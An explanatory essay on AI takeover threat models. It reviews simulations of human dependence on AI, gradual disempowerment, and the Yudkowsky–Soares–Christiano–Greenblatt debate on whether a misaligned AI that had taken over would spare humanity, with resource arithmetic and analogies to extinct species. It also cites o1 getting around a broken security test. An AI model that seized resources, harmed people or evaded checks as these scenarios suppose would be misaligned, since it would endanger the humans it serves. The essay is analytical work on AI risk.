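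Human population growth makes survival easier if AI's effect on people is limited. AI's complete dependence on people also protects them. If AI can't repair itself and people can repair less of it as their numbers fall, a shrinking human population leaves more AI systems broken after each failure. The number of AI systems then falls too, which gives people a chance to recover, so the human population never dwindles to nothing.

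If AI can sustain itself, luck could affect whether mutual benefit lasts. The more people there are, the more repairs they can do, and the more worthwhile it is for AI to help them. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions but different timings of shared failures. In 52% of them, helping became common enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. In one run where this didn't happen, fewer early failures let AI numbers grow too quickly for human repair capacity to keep up.

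These results depend on values that nobody has measured, such as how often AI lineages suffer failures like those in the model and how AI activity affects human population growth. Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose, assuming that AI couldn't restore itself. In only 2.4% of them, selection favoured enough helping for humans to survive. The figure was 99.7% with more favourable ranges for the failure rate, the burden of helping, people's accuracy and the amount of help they need. With the original ranges and an added 20% reward, it was 36.4%. Lo and Zhao point out that these percentages aren't probabilities of human survival.

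### A more favourable model

Chakraborty finds in a simulation that people and AI can settle into a stable partnership under moderate regulation. The simulation's coexistence score is high when people are doing well, AI is highly developed, regulation is strong and conflict is low. With moderate regulation, the score reaches 0.99. Without regulation, AI comes to dominate and the score is 0.32, while excessive regulation holds AI back and gives a score of 0.35.

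The result also depends on how developed AI is at the start. Chakraborty tried 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and initial regulation. Of these, 52.5% ended in coexistence, 40.5% in AI domination and 7% in a state where neither side gained much. Coexistence was common when AI started at a low or moderate level of development, and AI domination was common when it started at a high level.

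Several of the model's assumptions make a partnership more likely. In it, AI systems depend on people for data, energy, maintenance and permission to operate, and continue to as they develop. Their growth is also self-limiting. In the full mathematical version, people and AI both move towards whatever raises a shared score for safety, mutual benefit and low conflict. Real companies and AI systems have no such shared score, and may gain by making things worse for others.

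Chakraborty also proves that the full model always ends in the same stable state if regulation and other restraints are strong enough compared with the benefits of working together. This doesn't guarantee a good outcome for people, because a population can be stable and poor. The proof doesn't cover all the simulations either, since they have more than one possible end state.

Chakraborty's result contradicts Mohseni less than it seems to. Mohseni also finds that trade can benefit both sides while AI depends on people, but argues that this mutual benefit stops when the dependence ends. Chakraborty mostly leaves that possibility out. The simulated values are invented here too, so the 52.5% is not evidence of how likely coexistence is in the real world.

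### Institutions that need people

People could lose influence even if no AI system bargained or competed with them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that states, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they rely on human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If machines could produce its revenue and do its fighting, that reason would be weaker, even if the machines obeyed it fully.

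Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. Mohseni cites evidence that governments which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Strong institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, though Norway still needs its people to run nearly everything outside the oil industry.

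Even while AI depends on human work, most people may have little leverage. If workers in ten countries can maintain the same data centres, an AI or its owner can hire whoever asks for least, and competition drives their pay down to what they would get without a deal. People who control something nobody else can supply, such as the most advanced chip factories, have much more leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what AI needs, and this group remains better off than before until AI is over 90% independent, even if AI doesn't care about them at all. For everyone else to remain better off, AI's care for them must already be 0.81 when it is half independent, because in the example they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

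People may also lose the skills they would need to manage without AI. Lo and Zhao weigh the growth people give up to keep those skills against the risk of an AI failure. If staying independent reduces people's growth by 30% and each human generation has a 10% chance of a serious failure, selection favours about a third of people staying independent. If the chance falls to 3%, selection favours only a tenth doing so. More reliable AI could therefore leave fewer people able to evaluate or restrict it, although governments could pay for more independence than selection would produce.

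Mohseni recommends tracking how much AI depends on people as well as how capable it is. Engineers could measure how long a data centre can run without staff, how much of the work in a chip factory still has to be done by people, and how quickly a power grid fails when its operators leave. They would have to look at the whole supply chain, because a data centre that runs unattended for a year still depends on the people who make its replacement chips.

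## Would a far stronger AI leave people enough to live on?

An AI that didn't need people and had nothing to fear from them might still leave them alone. One argument for expecting this is that Earth's resources are tiny compared with those in space, so an AI that could build there would give up almost nothing by leaving people what they need.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

The Sun shines in every direction, and Earth catches only the light that hits its disc. If R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun:

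Earth's share = πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6,371 km)² ÷ (4 × (149.6 million km)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) could leave a gap for Earth and still collect 99.999999955% of the light. The food people eat contains even less energy, about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output.

Sparing Earth would mean giving up a larger share of the available resources if the AI wants matter rather than light. Earth's mass is about 3 millionths of the Sun's, while its share of the Sun's light is more than 6,000 times smaller. *on eating the sun*, an online essay, suggests that the Sun would be the best nearby material for building computers, since it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. An AI that took the Sun apart would have to light Earth some other way if it wanted people to live.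 This would take little of the Sun's mass, since fusing about four trillionths of it would release enough energy to replace Earth's sunlight for a billion years.

All of this assumes that an AI could build on such a scale, and nobody knows whether one could. If it could, few people on either side dispute that it would give up very little by sparing Earth. They disagree about whether it would make even that small sacrifice.

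### Why a low price may not be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the argument from abundance in 2024 by comparing the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. If Arnault has $170 billion, the same fraction of his wealth is:

$170 billion × 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ $77

Arnault could give $77 to a stranger without noticing, but that doesn't mean he will. Similarly, however large the solar system is, an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere for sunlight to reach Earth, because closing the gap would give it slightly more energy for its own goals. People might not be able to buy the sunlight either, because the AI could probably use it to produce more of what it wants than they could offer in exchange.

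An AI with a goal that can be fully satisfied might need only a few gigawatts, but Yudkowsky doubts that developers would stop at such a system, because they would regard an AI that left to run on one solar panel as a failure and train another. He also argues that even an AI with modest goals might build a more ambitious AI to do its work.

His evidence that training makes systems persistent is a 2024 security test in which part of the test failed to start. OpenAI's model o1 found a way to start it and completed the task. This shows that a model can work hard to get around an obstacle, but not that it would keep acquiring resources after finishing. Developers could want a system that persists at its task but limits the resources it uses.

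The comparison with Arnault can also support the other side. He gives money to charity, so it would be right to expect him to spend a small part of his fortune on other people. But he chooses the causes, and a particular stranger shouldn't count on benefiting. People would be in a better position than that stranger if training had given the AI some concern for them in particular, but in much the same position if the AI cared only about things it happened to prefer.

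### How little care would be enough?

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that a completely indifferent AI would destroy humanity for its resources, and that making an AI care about people even slightly would be almost as hard as aligning it fully. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in a reply, guessing that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion.

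Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend much more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI's preferences were even a little like people's, a slight concern for people could outweigh what it would gain by killing them. But the AI could also act on a slight wish to do something else with Earth, and people might not survive that.

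Ryan Greenblatt developed this argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects that sparing people would hinder the AI mainly by slowing its expansion while it moved them to safety or avoided wrecking the planet. He thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

Delay is costly because distant galaxies are moving away from us, and some that are reachable today will soon be out of reach forever. The limit is now roughly 16 billion light-years away, and each year it moves in by about one light-year. An AI that could travel at nearly the speed of light would therefore lose this share of the reachable universe by waiting a year:

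3 × 1 ÷ 16 billion ≈ 2 ten-billionths

The factor of 3 is there because volume depends on the cube of distance. If the reachable universe contains 20 billion galaxies, the AI loses about four of them.

Whether four galaxies is a lot depends on how the AI values resources. Suppose w is the value it places on people's survival. Its goal could take either of these forms:

payoff = number of galaxies + w

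payoff = ln(number of galaxies) + w

With the first goal, the AI would accept a year's delay only if it valued people's survival more than it valued four galaxies. With the second, each additional galaxy matters less to the AI than the one before, and w only has to be above 0.0000000002. As in Mohseni's model, how much the AI must care about people for them to survive depends heavily on whether additional resources keep their full value to it.

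In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one critic of Greenblatt's argument objected that an AI that cares slightly about people wouldn't necessarily give them a small share of its resources. A shopper who values peaches a hundred times as much as apples, for example, doesn't spend 1% of the budget on apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight care he means being willing to give up a small share, however large it is in absolute terms. He suggested that few people would kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy, even if they usually try to do the most good in total. His critics answered that this reluctance may be peculiar to human minds. Both sides are guessing, because no existing AI system has faced such a choice.

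The AI would also have to care about the right thing. Soares thinks an AI might care a little about something resembling people and still prefer to replace them with an improved version. Christiano has in mind a more specific kindness, a small wish to help existing weak beings get what they themselves want. He points out that humans evolved some of this kindness without anyone aiming for it. But humans are only one example, and people who want to help animals often disagree about what would be good for the animals.

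Even an AI that cared about people in the right way might leave them with very little. Greenblatt accepts that a slightly caring AI might keep people in shelters while its industry destroyed the rest of the biosphere. The people would survive, but someone who now owns a farm could end up with a room and a supply of food.

#### Could someone else pay?

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them as part of a trade with someone who did. Greenblatt considers trade with aliens the AI might eventually meet, and deals between agents that never communicate but predict each other's choices. The second kind extends the reasoning that might lead two copies of a model to cooperate. In the later comments, he gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough about people, for its own reasons, to spare them. He thought an AI that took such deals seriously was about 75% likely to have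 sufficient reason to spare people through trade, unless someone else offered it more for a different outcome.

The buyers might not want what people want. They might prefer digital copies, which take few resources to store and could be sold many times, or a few people kept in something like a zoo. Soares doesn't rule out such deals, but he doesn't think the possibility justifies telling people they would survive. People also can't check whether the buyers exist, so such deals are a poor basis for deciding whether to build the AI.

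Those who think an AI might spare people are still quite pessimistic. Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of involving billions of deaths. Greenblatt originally estimated that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He called his post low-effort and later became somewhat less optimistic. All these figures are conditional on misaligned AI taking over, so they don't measure how likely a takeover is.

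### Before machines can leave Earth

An AI that has yet to build anything in space has to start with what is on Earth, which has all the chip factories and power stations and most of the materials it could reach quickly. In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session for the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky accepts that an AI could leave people alone if it wanted to. If it didn't want to, he says, consuming the resources within easy reach would let it start colonising the universe slightly earlier.

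During this period people would need far more than ten-billionths of the available resources. According to one reply to Barnett's case for compromise, housing everyone at Bangladesh's population density would take over 5% of the world's land. That estimate is slightly high. At 1,300 people per square kilometre, 8.2 billion people would need 6.3 million square kilometres, which is 4.2% of all land, or nearly 5% if the ice sheets are excluded.

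Bangladesh's population density is calculated over all its land, including the farms that grow most of its staple food. But few places are as wet and fertile, so people elsewhere would need more farmland. The table gives three possibilities. The last column assumes that an AI needs a year to build its first large industry in space if it can use all the land on Earth, and proportionally longer if it can use less.

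| Land left to people | Share of world's land | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh's density, including farms | 4% | 2 weeks |
| The same, plus enough average wheat fields for everyone | 8% | 1 month |
| The same, plus all of today's farmland | 36% | 7 months |

The delays are probably overestimated, because machines could use deserts first and would also be short of things other than land. They still show why Greenblatt's estimate of less than a month depends on what people get to keep. He thinks leaving Earth largely intact and expanding in space instead would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably by less than one.

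A delay that a patient AI with no rivals would hardly notice could be very expensive for another AI:

| | Cost of a 1-month delay | Cost of a 7-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Patient AI with no rivals | 0.02 billionths of its resources | 0.1 billionths of its resources |
| AI that discounts the future by 10% a year | 0.9% of the value of its plans | 6% of the value of its plans |
| AI with an equal rival that doubles its industry every 3 months | Rival becomes 1.3 times as large | Rival becomes 5 times as large |

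The last row assumes that the AI stops growing while it makes room for people. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die out after a takeover. Expanding a few days sooner hardly increases the total that AI systems can eventually acquire, but it can greatly increase one system's share. Two rivals that both cared slightly about people could therefore still destroy humanity, unless they agreed to spare Earth and each could check that the other was complying.

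People could also be a threat during this period. Soares points out that people who had built one superintelligent AI could build another, which might compete with the first. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could guard against people with far less than a trillionth of its resources. A weaker system would need a larger share, and killing people might be its easiest way to win. If people realised that machines were about to make Earth uninhabitable, they would probably resist, which would give even a system that had meant to spare most of them a reason to attack.

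The greatest danger may come after machines stop needing human workers but before they can easily expand in space. The length of this period depends on how quickly an AI can move its industry off Earth.

### Harm from industry that wants nothing people own

People could lose what they need without anyone competing for it. A factory that poisons a river harms the people who fish downstream even if its owner doesn't want the fish. Christiano thinks rapid industrial growth wrecking the climate is a more plausible and more important risk than an AI blocking the Sun.

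Waste heat alone could do this, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Human energy use now releases about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre, which climate scientists expect to warm the planet by about 3°C in the long run. Machines would have to release this much heat to have a similar effect:

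4 watts × 510 trillion square metres ≈ 2,000 terawatts

This is about a hundred times humanity's total energy use today. If data centres' energy use doubled every year from its 2025 level, it would reach this amount in about 15 years. If it doubled every five years, it would take about 75 years.

How much an AI's energy use would heat the planet depends on where the energy comes from. Fusion plants would add heat even if they emitted no carbon dioxide, and so would power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, although they may absorb more of it than pale desert sand does. An AI that used fusion instead of solar panels could therefore take less land from people, but it would heat the planet more. To avoid both, it would have to build much of its industry off Earth.

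AI systems have some reason to protect the climate, since chips are easier to cool in cold air and floods can destroy data centres. But these systems could keep running in conditions that would kill people.

Owning land wouldn't protect people from this kind of harm, but they might be able to pay the AI to prevent it. Suppose releasing heat on Earth instead of in space saves an AI 10 units and does 1,000 units of harm to people. If people have something worth more than 10 units to the AI, both sides gain from a deal. The price could be low because it depends on what the AI saves, not on how much people suffer. If people had nothing to offer, the AI would keep releasing the heat even though the harm was a hundred times the benefit.

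### How humans have treated other species

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a law professor, argues that species of unequal strength usually coexist without either destroying the other. Sometimes they help each other. Ethiopian wolves leave young gelada monkeys alone, and the geladas let the wolves hunt rodents among them, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. Sometimes avoiding the other species is easier than fighting it, as when swimmers keep away from jellyfish. Most of the time, the stronger species ignores the weaker one, as people ignore most plankton.

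Brennan-Marquez sees no reason why greater intelligence should change this pattern. Greater capability would make it easier for an AI to kill people, but also to avoid them or cooperate with them. He accepts that indifference can be deadly, citing rainforest species whose habitat people have destroyed.

The record partly supports him if we count species. Between 1% and 2% of known mammal and bird species have gone extinct since 1500. But extinction takes time, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature lists about a quarter of mammal species as threatened.

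Large land animals have done much worse. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, the world lost roughly two thirds of its genera (groups of closely related species) of land mammals weighing more than 44 kilograms. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss was caused by human hunting and how much by a changing climate. Even so, the extinction rate can range from under 2% to over 60%, depending on the comparison chosen.

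Plankton and jellyfish are poor comparisons for people because they live where humans don't build houses or grow food. Farms cover about a third of the world's land, or nearly half of the land that isn't desert, bare rock or ice. The animals that used to live there lost their habitat because people could use it too. Humans would be in a similar position if AI systems used fertile plains, and in a much better one if the systems used deserts or space instead.

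A species can also survive while most of its members die. In 2018 the biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that wild mammals make up about 4% of the world's mammals by weight, livestock about 60%, and people the rest. They also estimated that wild land mammals weigh about a seventh of what they did before the large animals began to disappear. If the human population fell by the same proportion, more than a billion people could be left, so humanity wouldn't be extinct, but few would call that a peaceful equilibrium.

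Whales are a useful test of the claim that greater ability favours avoidance as much as killing. In the nineteenth century, petroleum products replaced whale oil in lamps, so people had less need to hunt whales. But whalers also got steamships and explosive harpoons, found other uses for the oil, and killed far more whales in the twentieth century than before. They reduced the number of Antarctic blue whales by more than 99%. The species survived partly because governments eventually banned hunting it, and its numbers have slowly grown since.

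That ban also supports Christiano's view, because people gave something up for animals that couldn't force them to. Governments have protected about 17% of the world's land, partly for wildlife, and that is far more than a billionth of what people have. But much of that land is high, dry or remote, so farmers and builders had little use for it.

Human concern for wildlife has often been too weak to save animals on land that people wanted, even though it is far stronger than the concern for people that Greenblatt thinks an AI would need in order to spare them. Sparing those animals meant giving up farms and timber, while an AI established in space would give up almost nothing by sparing people. An AI whose industry was still on Earth would have to give up more, so its choice would be closer to the one people faced with wildlife.
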